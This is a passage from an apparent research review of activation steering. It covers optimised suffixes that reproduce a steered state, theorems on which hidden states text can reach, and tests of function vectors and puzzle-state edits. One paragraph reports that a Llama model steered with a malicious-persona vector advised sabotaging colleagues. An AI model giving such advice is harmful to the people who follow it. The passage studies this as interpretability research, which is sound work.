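With α = 1, the continuous suffix matched the target more closely and also produced German more often. It succeeded on 96.7% of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 53.3% for real-token suffixes, and on 93.3% in Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 80%. With α = 2, it scored 93.3% in Gemma but only 70% in Qwen, where real-token suffixes had reached 96.7%. Some of Qwen's answers were empty. Akar suspects that the steering vector was too strong and pushed the hidden states to extreme values. If so, the real-token suffixes did better in Qwen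 partly because they matched the target less closely.

Akar also searched for a single suffix that would work on many prompts, using 20 prompts for the search and 30 new ones for testing. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate fell from 90% on the search prompts to 73.3% on the new ones. It fell from 95% to 80% in Qwen3-1.7B and stayed about the same in Llama-3.2-3B (95% and 96.7%).

In a variant of this experiment, a larger language model rewrote the suffix as readable text partway through the search, which then continued from the new wording. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, success on the new prompts rose from 73.3% to 96.7% in Gemma, but the final distance to the target didn't clearly change. Suffixes at a similar distance from the target can evidently differ a lot in how well they work.

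A small distance doesn't guarantee the behaviour, for several reasons. The measure covers only the template positions at four layers, while the answer depends on every layer. As the model writes, it can also attend directly to the suffix tokens, which the measure doesn't include. Squared distance is also the same for all errors of the same size, even if they affect the answer differently. If later layers used only the first of two numbers, an error of (0, 5) would be harmless, while a smaller error of (2, 0) might change the answer. For a second, safety-related behaviour, Akar found that a suffix could closely match the target hidden states without producing the behaviour.

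Heyman and Vandeputte found a related problem when they trained steering vectors to imitate written instructions about answer format, using a steering strength that varied from token to token. They trained the vectors either to bring the model's hidden states as close as possible to those the instruction had produced, or to make the resulting answer text as likely as possible. When they steered a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, the model followed 39% of instructions after training on hidden states and 55% after training on the answer text. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 22% and 63%.

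For some of these instructions, training hardly reduced the distance, probably because a single direction couldn't reproduce the instruction's effect. The lower scores therefore don't show that closely matching an instruction's hidden states fails. For personality traits such as flattery, training on hidden states usually worked better than training on the answer. Matching seems useful when the chosen form of steering can achieve it and the target comes from a run in which the model actually showed the behaviour. Akar's target came from a steered run instead, so matching it could also reproduce the steering vector's faults.

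A distance is easier to interpret next to a natural comparison. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much hidden states differ between differently worded instructions for the same trait. From layer 10 onwards in Llama-3.2-3B, their best imitation of an instruction to flatter the user was closer to that instruction's hidden states than other wordings of it were. Akar compares each distance only with its value at the start of the search, which shows progress towards the target but not whether the remaining distance is small compared with the differences between ordinary German instructions.

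Activation matching can therefore show that a text moves certain hidden states towards those of a steered run, but it does not establish that this movement causes the German answers. One test would be to keep the suffix in the prompt, remove the resemblance to the steered state, and see whether the model still answers in German.

### Would a written instruction be better evidence?

An optimised suffix may work for reasons largely unrelated to how the model handles ordinary requests. Akar's tests of the suffixes on other models give some reason to suspect this. The unreadable suffix found for Gemma-2-2B produced German on 65% of prompts in an older Gemma model of similar size, but on 5% in the larger Gemma-2-9B. The suffix for Qwen3-1.7B worked on 95% of prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 60% in Qwen3-4B, and the one for Llama-3.2-3B worked on 95% in Llama-3.2-1B.

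After GPT-5.5 rewrote it, the suffix for Gemma-2-2B worked on every prompt when tested on Gemma-2-9B, though the prompts were different. The obvious explanation is that the rewritten suffix asked for German in words that any of these models could follow, but Akar doesn't print the suffixes, so readers can't check this. In Gemma-2-2B, rewriting the suffix only at the end of the search gave 70% success with GPT-5.5 and none with Llama-3.1-8B.

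The continuous suffix can't be read either, because the tokens nearest to its vectors are a poor guide to what it does. When Akar replaced each vector with the most similar token embedding, the resulting text produced no German answers. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) had already reported that a continuous prompt can solve a task almost as well as the best one found while its nearest tokens spell out an arbitrary text, even the description of a contradictory task.

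Models also process optimised prompts differently from natural ones even when the outputs are similar. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) studied two models from OPT, an older Meta family. They gave the models human-written and machine-generated prompts that asked for facts, such as which continent a place belongs to, and measured how much the prompts activated the same MLP units, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type, but 13 to 26 between prompts of different types.

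Their results also bear on activation matching. Pairs of human-written prompts that activated more of the same units also produced the same answer more often, with a correlation of 0.66 in the smaller model. For pairs of one human-written prompt and one machine-generated prompt made of real tokens, the correlation was 0.01. A similarity measure that predicts behaviour among ordinary prompts may therefore predict very little about the behaviour of an optimised one.

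Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found a similar difference in newer models. They generated prompts that looked like gibberish but produced nearly the same outputs as natural prompts, and tested 17 open models, including chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Simple classifiers could distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a small part of the hidden state at the last token. In the chat models, the next-token predictions that the researchers read from each layer were similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, differed in the middle layers, and became similar again only in the last few. Akar's four layers in Gemma-2-2B are mostly among those middle layers.

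This means that a direction derived from an optimised suffix can partly reflect how strange the suffix is, as well as anything related to German. But it doesn't prove that optimised prompts rely on a separate mechanism. Melamed and colleagues also set the most distinctive components of the hidden state to zero, and in most layers this affected both kinds of prompt about equally. They also selected their prompts by output, whereas Akar's suffixes were selected by hidden state and so might resemble written instructions more closely.

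A written instruction such as "Please answer in German" avoids the circularity because nobody chose its words to imitate a particular vector. If adding the difference it makes to the hidden states causes the model to answer other prompts in German, that success doesn't depend on an earlier steering vector. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* used this approach with instructions for 19 languages. It added just enough of the direction to bring the hidden state's projection onto it to the average for prompts that contain the instruction. The other components of the new state may still be unusual.

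Directions derived from written instructions also have by-products. The researchers checked which vocabulary tokens each direction made more likely. The top tokens for the German direction included common German words such as "die" and "im". Those for the Urdu direction included "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are associated with the language but aren't instructions to write in it.

Akar came close to comparing the two sources in an experiment that started the search from "Please answer in German" instead of a meaningless string. The final success rates were much the same as before: 86.7% in Gemma-2-2B, 100% in Llama-3.2-3B, 90% in Qwen3-1.7B and 93.3% in Qwen3-4B. But the thesis reports neither a score for the unaltered instruction nor a vector derived from it. Without these, we can't tell whether an optimised suffix is a better or worse source of a direction than the plain instruction.

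One set of optimised suffixes in the thesis would avoid the round trip. For comparison, Akar optimised these suffixes without using the steering vector, to make the model begin with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). They produced German on 36.7% of prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% in Qwen3-1.7B, but Akar didn't derive vectors from them. If such a vector worked and pointed in nearly the same direction as one from a written instruction, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared representation, although both vectors might still promote a few typical German openings more than German in general.

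## Could any text put the model into the steered state?

A hidden state is reachable if some text would produce it in the unmodified model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that using steering results as evidence about how a model normally works assumes the model could plausibly be in the altered state. If the steered state is unreachable, later layers are processing an input that never occurs in ordinary use, and their response may be poor evidence of what they normally do. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that common interventions do move hidden states away from natural ones, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes misleadingly.

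*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always puts the model into a state that no text can produce. The proof builds on an earlier theorem about unsteered models.

### Different prompts give different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at their last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $w^2 - 1$ is zero only at 1 and −1, so a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being a solution.

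It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. Nikolaou and colleagues showed how to construct one for any pair. Randomly chosen starting weights then give the two prompts different states with probability 1 ("almost surely"), and the researchers proved that this remains true after training. Exceptions require deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens the same embedding.

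A comparison of about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models also found no two prompts that produced identical states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 at the end.

If every prompt has its own state, it should be possible to work backwards from states to text. The SipIt algorithm does this one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". SipIt tries each letter as the first token and keeps "a", because its state matches the first recorded state. It then compares the states of "a a", "a b" and "a c" with the second recorded state, and finds that "a b" matches. In GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error. It still works when the recorded states contain small errors, as long as these are less than half the smallest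 distance between the states of any two candidate tokens.

### Why steering misses the reachable states

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so only finitely many prompts are possible, and they can produce only finitely many states. These states lie in a continuous space. Suppose the only reachable states are (2, 1), (5, 5) and (9, 2). Steering from (2, 1) reaches one of the other two only if the added vector is exactly (3, 4) or (7, 1). A random vector has zero probability of matching either, and the same is true for any finite list. Mishra and colleagues proved this for random vectors and randomly initialised models. The result carries over to trained models because training keeps the states of different prompts distinct.

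Experimenters don't usually steer with random vectors, though. A difference-of-means vector depends on the same weights as the hidden states, so adding it might always lead from one reachable state to another. The researchers wrote the distance between the steered state and another prompt's natural state as a function of the weights alone. This function is also real-analytic, so they again needed only one setting of the weights that makes the distance nonzero. They constructed such settings for difference-of-means vectors with at least two prompts on each side. With a single prompt on each side, the result can fail because the vector is $h(x') - h(x)$, and adding it to $h(x)$ gives $h(x')$.

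The proof also assumes that, within each side, no position has the same token in every prompt. Chat prompts break this assumption because they share a template. The proof can probably be fixed, since tokens common to both sides tend to cancel in the subtraction.

An experimenter could still choose a vector that steers the model into a particular reachable state, such as (3, 4) in the example above. But Mishra and colleagues consider steering that adds the same vector at every position. For the steered run to keep matching the other prompt, the two prompts' unsteered states would have to differ by exactly that vector at the next token too, and they proved that this almost surely doesn't happen. Matching a whole text would require the same difference at every token.

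These results depend on text being made of separate tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that if the input could be any sequence of vectors, GPT-style models could almost always produce any final hidden states. The reason is easiest to see when a layer's input is a single number $x$. The layer adds an update to $x$, and because it normalises $x$ first, the update stays within fixed limits, say between −5 and 5. As $x$ runs from very negative to very positive values, so does $x$ plus the update, and because this sum changes continuously, it passes through every number in between. The theorem lets every input vector vary, not just those in the suffix, so it doesn't guarantee that a continuous suffix could reach any chosen state at the template positions. But it helps explain why Akar's continuous suffixes could get closer to the target than suffixes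 made of real tokens.

### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They tested two steering vectors with 10 prompts each, recorded the hidden states at every prompt token, and ran SipIt on those states. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the unsteered states. It failed on the steered states at the first token of every prompt in all three models, because no token in the vocabulary gave a matching state.

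When asked "How would you advise someone who wants to get ahead in their career quickly?", Llama normally suggested setting clear goals and building a network. When steered with a vector for a malicious persona, it recommended sabotaging other people. At each position, the researchers then picked the token whose natural state was nearest to the steered state. These tokens reproduced the original question word for word, and the model answered it with its usual advice when it wasn't steered. Most other reconstructions also matched their original prompts, even at high steering strengths.

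The original token can remain the nearest one even after steering moves the state a long way, so the reconstruction doesn't show that steering barely moves the state. Suppose the original token's state is (0, 0), another token's state is (2, 0), and steering adds (0.5, 10). The steered state is now 10.01 from the original and 10.11 from the other token. The original is still nearest, although the state moved five times the distance between the two tokens. The nearest token changes only if the vector moves the state far enough towards another token's state. The test therefore shows that the steering vector didn't act like a change of word, which is unsurprising for a vector that represents a persona.

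The failure at the first token is also weaker evidence than it looks, because SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. Only the fixed tokens that open the template come before the first token of the user's message, so the search has one candidate state per vocabulary token. A longer prompt, with an instruction before the question, would allow many more. A suffix comes after this token, so it can't change the state there. The tests therefore provide little evidence about steering at the template positions, which come after the whole prompt and any suffix.

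### Exact matches and near misses

The theorems are about exact equality, which almost any change would break. They give the same conclusion for α = 0.000001 as for α = 10, although the smaller change would almost never affect the output. Computers store hidden states with limited precision, so exact matches are possible in practice. The theorems don't cover this, but Mishra and colleagues got similar results with a version of Llama whose weights were stored in 4 bits.

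An unreachable state could therefore be extremely close to a natural state or very far from all of them. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close it is for future work, but that question matters more than reachability for interpreting a steering experiment.

Some evidence suggests that small departures from natural states matter little. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved hidden states along circles and measured how quickly the output of a later layer changed. It changed slowly around natural states, so small disturbances there shrank relative to disturbances elsewhere. They call such a region a basin. In Llama, states from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three separate basins, and steering could move a state from one to another.

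One experiment steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese with a difference of means at layer 16. The most likely next token was then Chinese in 59% of cases and clearly non-Chinese in 17%, while the rest could belong to either language. Tuning the strength on other examples raised the share of Chinese tokens to 68%. Choosing a strength for each state, so that it landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin, raised the share to 69%. On text from a different source, the share rose from 75% to 78%. Landing in the right basin evidently matters more than landing on an exact point, since none of these methods aimed for a state that some text would produce.

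Even so, a state can look statistically ordinary without being natural. Finlayson and colleagues generated artificial states with the same average and the same correlations between components as natural ones. Natural states generally grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones often shrank. This difference separated the two kinds almost perfectly at the best layer in each of three models. After more layers, the artificial states began to grow at the same rate as natural ones, which suggests the model had moved them towards more natural regions. Some of these experiments removed all earlier text except a start token, so they mainly show what the MLPs do.

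Distance also matters when natural states lie along a curve, such as the circle representing the days of the week. If two days are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the point halfway along a straight line between them is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which represents no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering along a straight line with steering along a fitted curve, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Following the curve gave outputs much closer to those of the unsteered model. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result when steering a model towards a particular distribution of next-token predictions. The straight path led to predictions far from the intended distribution, while the curved path stayed closer.

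### What happens to a suffix-derived direction

When the suffix is in the prompt, every hidden state is reachable because actual text produced it. Steering without the suffix can reproduce the template tokens' states at a single layer by adding the difference that the suffix made there for the same prompt, at α = 1. Averaging this difference across prompts, rescaling it or adding it to another prompt generally loses the exact match.

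The earlier attention example shows how. The suffix changed one prompt's output from (2, 0) to (1.5, 1) and another's from (0, 2) to (0, 2.5). For the first prompt, three small alterations all miss the target:

| Vector added to (2, 0) | Result | Distance from (1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own difference, α = 1 | (1.5, 1) | 0 |
| Its own difference, α = 2 | (1, 2) | 1.12 |
| The other prompt's difference | (2, 0.5) | 0.71 |
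| The average difference | (1.75, 0.75) | 0.35 |

A miss may not matter, because the averaged state might be very close to one that "Please reply in German" would produce for the same question. It is more useful to compare the size of the miss with the natural variation among different instructions for the same thing. Most of the German suffixes worked even though they only approximately matched the steered states.

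Even the exact match at α = 1 lasts only until the next layer, where the template tokens can attend to the suffix in the original run but not in the steered run, which has no suffix. In principle, an altered token can make up for the missing suffix. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that changing the state of one existing token can exactly reproduce the effect of an appended token on the output of one attention head, if all other states stay fixed.

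The idea is to make one token contribute what two would. Suppose the existing token has an attention weight of 3 (before the head scales the weights to add up to 1) and a value of (2, 0), and the appended token has a weight of 1 and a value of (2, 4). Together they contribute the same as one token with a weight of 4 and a value of (2, 1). Changing the existing token's state can give it this weight and value if the head's weight on the token can change without affecting the value.

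The required weight depends on the query, the vector that the head computes from the attending token's hidden state, so a change that works for one token may not work for the next. The match is exact for a family of queries. For any other query, Zhu and Zhu proved that the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from that family. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the error grew with this distance and tended to be larger for longer prompts. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the match extends to a whole model. Their result is compatible with that of Mishra and colleagues, because a head can give the same output even when the altered token is in a state that no text would produce.

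The model's own answer can also bring it back towards ordinary states. Once a steered model has written "Bienen finden", an unsteered model given the same text would probably continue in German too. Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the last prompt token often had much of the same effect as steering throughout the answer. They couldn't tell whether the effect persisted through the altered state or through the words already written. If it persisted through the words, a fully German answer might need an unnatural state only for its opening.

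A constant vector added throughout the answer is less like a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much an instruction to flatter the user changed the hidden states in Llama-3.2-3B. The instruction changed them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so adding the same amount at every token produces a different pattern.

### Steering and examples as ways to shift a belief

We might still learn something about how prompts work from steering, even if the two never produce identical states. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues argue that both change how strongly a model believes that a certain pattern of answers is called for. In their Bayesian account, examples in the prompt act as evidence for the pattern, while steering changes the model's prior belief, which it holds before seeing any evidence.

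Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives an answer that fits the pattern, and $N$ the number of examples in the prompt. The model of belief is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{\kappa}$$

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when $p$ is 50%. On the right, $b$ is the starting belief, $a$ gives the effect of steering at strength α, and $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ describe how evidence accumulates. Since $\kappa$ is less than 1, each example adds less than the one before.

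Suppose $b$ = −4, $a$ = 2, $\gamma$ = 1 and $\kappa$ = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero when the square root of $N$ is 4, so it takes 16 examples to make the pattern as likely as not. It takes only 4 examples with α = 1, and 36 with α = −1. Steering can change the output a lot near the crossing point. With 9 examples, for instance, moving from α = 0 to α = 1 raises $p$ from 27% to 73%.

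The formula predicts that the probability follows an S-shaped curve as $N^{\kappa}$ increases, and also as steering strength increases. It also predicts that the two effects add in the log-odds, so the steering strength determines how many examples are needed for the probability to reach 50%.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Their five main datasets described personas that the model normally avoids, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. They used up to 128 examples and 29 steering strengths, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 sets of examples for each combination. They fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ separately for each dataset.

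All three predictions held up well. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and observed probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the number of examples needed to reach 50% was 0.97. Results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also worked, with a correlation of 0.96, for a task in which examples taught Llama to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences about finance.

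The formula breaks down at large steering strengths, where the effect on the log-odds was no longer steady and answers moved towards chance. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages, so the model's response to a particular set of examples can differ.

Mishra and colleagues call this account a useful abstraction but deny that examples and steering are equivalent inside the model. Steering can produce states that no set of examples would reproduce. They tested prompts with up to 64 examples of a steered behaviour. In Llama, more examples made the behaviour more common but moved the hidden states further from the steered ones.

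This reply is weaker than it seems because examples change much more than one belief. Suppose the second number in a hidden state represents the belief, and steering moves the state from (0, 0) to (0, 2). If examples move it to (5, 2), its distance from the steered state increases from 2 to 5, even though the belief now matches exactly. Many different states can contain the same belief, so a difference between two states doesn't show that their beliefs differ.

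But the good fit doesn't show that examples and steering change the same internal variable either. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between two logits, and the model computes logits from a running sum of contributions. Two unrelated contributions to that sum could therefore add up in the log-odds just as two changes to one belief would. A preference for the word "yes" can't explain the results, because "no" was the matching answer for half the statements. Examples and steering could still affect the answer through other separate routes.

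A more direct test would start with unsteered runs. If examples and steering act on the same belief, adding examples should increase the hidden state's projection onto the steering direction. Holding that projection fixed should then make the examples much less effective.

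## Does steering write a value that later computation uses?

Steering might change a value that the model goes on to use, just as changing a variable in a computer program changes the result of every later step that reads it, or it might only make certain answers more likely. The two are hard to tell apart for a behaviour like answering in German, because no rule determines exactly what the model should do next. Shih and colleagues therefore trained models on a puzzle with known rules, edited one value inside the model and checked whether the next step followed from the edit. They then tested whether a common kind of steering vector works similarly.

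### Editing a value in a puzzle

A state in the puzzle has two visible bits and a third bit that depends on the order of the moves so far. The paper calls this the hidden bit, but "order bit" avoids confusion with hidden states. The state 11/0 has visible bits 1 and 1 and order bit 0. The prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves. Move Q flips the first visible bit, move T flips the second, and two other moves undo Q and T.

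The order bit follows one of two rules, named Q8 and D8 after the mathematical groups they come from. The Q8 rule can be written so that Q also flips the order bit if the first visible bit is 1, and T flips it if exactly one visible bit is 1. Starting from 00/0, T followed by Q leads to 11/0, while Q followed by T leads to 11/1.

Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write out the state after every move before giving its final answer. Suppose it has just written 11/1. At layer 12, on the token that shows the order bit, the researchers added the difference between the average hidden states for 11/0 and 11/1:

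$$h' = h + \Pi\,(\bar{h}_{11/0} - \bar{h}_{11/1})$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies within 16 directions, which the researchers chose because they separate the two values of the order bit. The edit is at most as long as the difference between two averages of ordinary hidden states, so it stays within the natural scale. The text still reads 11/1, but if the model uses the edited value, its next step should start from 11/0:

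| Next move | From the written state, 11/1 | From the edited state, 11/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 01/0 | 01/1 |
| T | 10/1 | 10/0 |

On new puzzles, the model's next order bit followed the edited state 80% of the time under the Q8 rule and 91% under the D8 rule. It followed the edited state about 2% of the time when the edit used 16 random directions, or only the part of the difference outside the chosen directions.

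An edit could achieve this without changing any state, by making the token for one value of the bit more likely. To rule this out, the move-swap test keeps the edit the same and changes the next move. In the example, a push towards 0 would give the right order bit after T but the wrong one after Q. Predictions matched the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points for Q8 and 68 for D8. Since the bit has only two values, this means predictions matched the actual move about 79% and 84% of the time.

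The edit might also have supplied the next step. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the model may already have worked out the next state when it writes the current one, and its hidden state could contain both. In the conflicting-continuation test, the researchers replaced the average for 11/0 with the hidden state from a single real run that had reached 11/0. They chose a run whose next order bit differed from the one that the current move should produce. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases for Q8 and 90% for D8, so it usually wasn't copying the other run's next step.

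These tests are strong evidence that later computation applies the puzzle's rules to the edited value. Mistral-7B, a model from a different family, followed the edited state even more often after the same training (93% and 94%).

In the earlier tests, the model continued from correct states that the researchers supplied. When it wrote the states itself, the researchers kept only runs that were correct up to the edited token. The next bit followed the edit in 66% of cases for Q8, below the 70% threshold for success that they had set in advance, and in 90% for D8. The final answer followed the edit in 72% of cases for Q8 and 85% for D8.

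The researchers traced how the edit reached the next step. For Q8, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next order bit, removed 94% of the edit's effect. For D8, no single connection removed more than 24%, and blocking four together removed about 69%. With the Q8 connection blocked, the model apparently still got about 80% of predictions right on unedited runs, so it may have another way to obtain the bit in those runs.

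Of the 16 directions, one was enough for Q8 and two were enough for D8. For D8, the direction that captured most of the difference between the means failed on its own. The largest component of a difference of means is therefore not necessarily the part that later layers use.

The effect of the edit depended on training, since the same edit left the next bit at chance in the original Qwen model and in one trained to give only final answers. A probe could read the order bit perfectly at the edited token in these models too, because the token itself shows the bit. Neither model had learned to write the next state, so the chance result partly reflects that they couldn't do the puzzle. The experiment shows that an edit can write a usable value in a model trained to write such values down, but ordinary language models may not store instructions or tasks in the same form.

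### Function vectors

To see whether ordinary steering works like the puzzle edit, Shih and colleagues used function vectors, which are meant to represent tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found these vectors using prompts with several worked examples of a task. They shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, then looked for attention heads that restored the right answer when their outputs were replaced with their averages from unshuffled prompts. In GPT-J, an older open model, they summed the average outputs of the ten most effective heads to make the function vector.

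Adding this vector about a third of the way through GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The same vector produces different answers for different words, so it can't just be promoting one answer. It also does more than promote a set of typical answers. When Todd and colleagues built a new vector to favour the same top 100 tokens as the vector for opposites, the new vector reached only 5% accuracy, compared with 48% for the original.

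Shih and colleagues built a function vector for the Q8 puzzle from five attention heads. It produced the intended next bit in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for their own edit. But it was about 2.2 times as long as that edit and pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 between the two (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). They conclude that the function vector doesn't directly write the value they had found, although later layers might convert it into that value.

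Much of the effect might also come from the function vector's component along the successful edit. By their numbers, this component is typically over half as long as the edit itself (2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56). Removing it from the function vector and testing what remains would help settle the question.

### Comparing steering with the model's own states

Word tasks have no puzzle state to edit, so Shih and colleagues tested whether a function vector recreates the hidden state that the model reaches when it does the task normally. They had Llama-3.1-8B translate English to Spanish and Qwen2.5-7B change verbs from present to past tense. For each new question, they wrote two prompts with the same ten examples, one with the correct answers and one with the answers shuffled. The shuffled prompt might pair "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro".

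Each intervention changed the final token's hidden state in the shuffled prompt. The researchers measured how much this raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to an alternative. As a reference, they replaced the final token's state with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every layer after it. This made the model prefer the correct answer on all 64 questions in both settings. It was almost bound to work, since by the last layer it has copied the state from which the model predicts the answer. Its purpose is to set the scale, so the table gives the other effects as percentages of it:

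| Change to the final token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt state, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its chosen strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| *Other directions, as long as the function vector:* | | |
| This question's own natural change | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for a different task | 67% | −3% |
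| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

The natural change is the difference between the final token's states in the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors that worked had lengths of 211 in Qwen and 20 in Llama, which are 77 and 26 times the natural length. Shortening them to the natural length removed nearly all of their effect, so steering at these layers did not work by recreating the state that the correct prompt produces.

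The choice of layer probably explains much of this. The heads that supplied the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the researchers added the vectors after layers 7 and 8, where the vectors worked best. On an ordinary run, those heads have not yet run at that point. After the one-layer patch, they still read the shuffled examples and bring back information about the wrong pairs. The vector could still resemble a natural state at a later layer.

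An earlier experiment shows that patching in a single natural state can largely replace the examples in a prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, recorded a middle-layer state at the last token of a prompt with examples and put it into a prompt without any, using separate questions to choose the layer. Across 18 tasks, the patched prompts kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave, while prompts with neither examples nor a patch kept only 10 to 20%.

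Hendel and colleagues also tested patches that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet, a patch for capitalizing letters made the model give capitals 77% of the time. When the examples gave the past tense and the patch was for the "-ing" form, the model followed the patch 95% of the time. A single state can therefore represent a task strongly enough to override the prompt. The failed patches in Qwen and Llama tested only two particular layers and one token position, so they don't establish whether these models have such states elsewhere.

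The model might store information about the task at other positions, which a test of the final token alone would miss. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) also patched the answer tokens within the examples.

### How large is a natural change?

Function vectors are much longer than the natural change partly because researchers average the heads' output on correct prompts without subtracting their output on shuffled prompts. The vectors therefore include anything the heads produce on both. Shih and colleagues also multiplied their vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. If the lengths they report include this multiplication, the original vectors were only about 5 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 2.6 times as long in Llama.

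Large multipliers are common in these experiments. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the best multiplier between 1 and 25 for Gemma-2-2B and between 1 and 4 for Llama-3.2-1B. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried values from 0.5 to 5 with function vectors made from differences of means. According to *Steering off Course* (2025), some models respond at a strength of 1 while others need a different value.

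The same α can be a relatively large change in one layer or model and a small one in another, because hidden states vary in length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the current hidden state's length. This makes strengths easier to compare, but a vector a tenth as long as the hidden state could still be many times longer than any change that ordinary prompts make in that direction. To check this, experimenters have to measure how much ordinary prompts change the hidden state in that direction at the same layer and position.

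Steering with a large vector can also be less specific. In Llama, only the intended function vector had a substantial effect among vectors of equal length. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one, and even a random direction had some effect. The two tests also differed in task, layer and strength, so this isn't evidence that Llama models generally respond more selectively than Qwen models. The researchers chose both settings because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often function vectors work.

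*VERS* (2026) steers a model by describing a hidden state in words, editing the description and converting the change back into a vector. Adding a vector for doubt once, between two paragraphs of the model's written reasoning, raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 9% to 35%. At points where the model would normally have hesitated, a vector for continuing without doubt lowered that share from 97% to 74%. The researchers kept the strength low because stronger control edits also suppressed doubt, so a test at high strength could not have shown that the effect depended on the edit's meaning.

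### What happens to the vector afterwards?

An added vector might need to be unnaturally large only at first, if later layers quickly turn it into an ordinary representation of the task. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a function vector and subtracting it at a later layer. The subtraction doesn't undo the changes the vector caused in what the layers in between compute. If those changes were enough to represent the task, steering should still work after the subtraction.

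Subtracting the steering vector early removed the effect for all 14 vectors tested. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction happened at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen or layers 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By then, unrelated vectors of the same length could also leave an effect. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the model quickly turns the vector into a separate representation of the task.

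But a value that the model uses could fail this test too. In the Q8 puzzle, the edit is at layer 12, and the most important attention connection reads it at layer 22. Subtracting the edit at layer 15 would presumably restore the original value before that connection could read it. Failing the test shows that the effect still depends on the added vector, which could be either a value the model uses or a crude push.

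Another experiment tested whether function vectors strengthen whichever answer the model represents as correct. It assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then switched the labels while keeping the task the same. If the vectors carried a general signal for the correct answer, the label they promoted should have switched too. The reported averages imply that the vectors in Qwen moved the model towards the same label both times, by about 1.4 units of log-likelihood when that label was wrong and 0.8 when it was right. In Llama, they moved the model towards one label by about 0.5 when it was wrong and had almost no effect when it was right.

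This result rules out a general signal for correctness and suggests that part of the effect depends on particular output tokens, as in the relabelling experiments by Gao and colleagues. It is weaker evidence against a representation of the task, because there is no obvious reason to expect a vector for translating into Spanish to favour the correct one of two arbitrary labels.

### Applying the tests to a suffix

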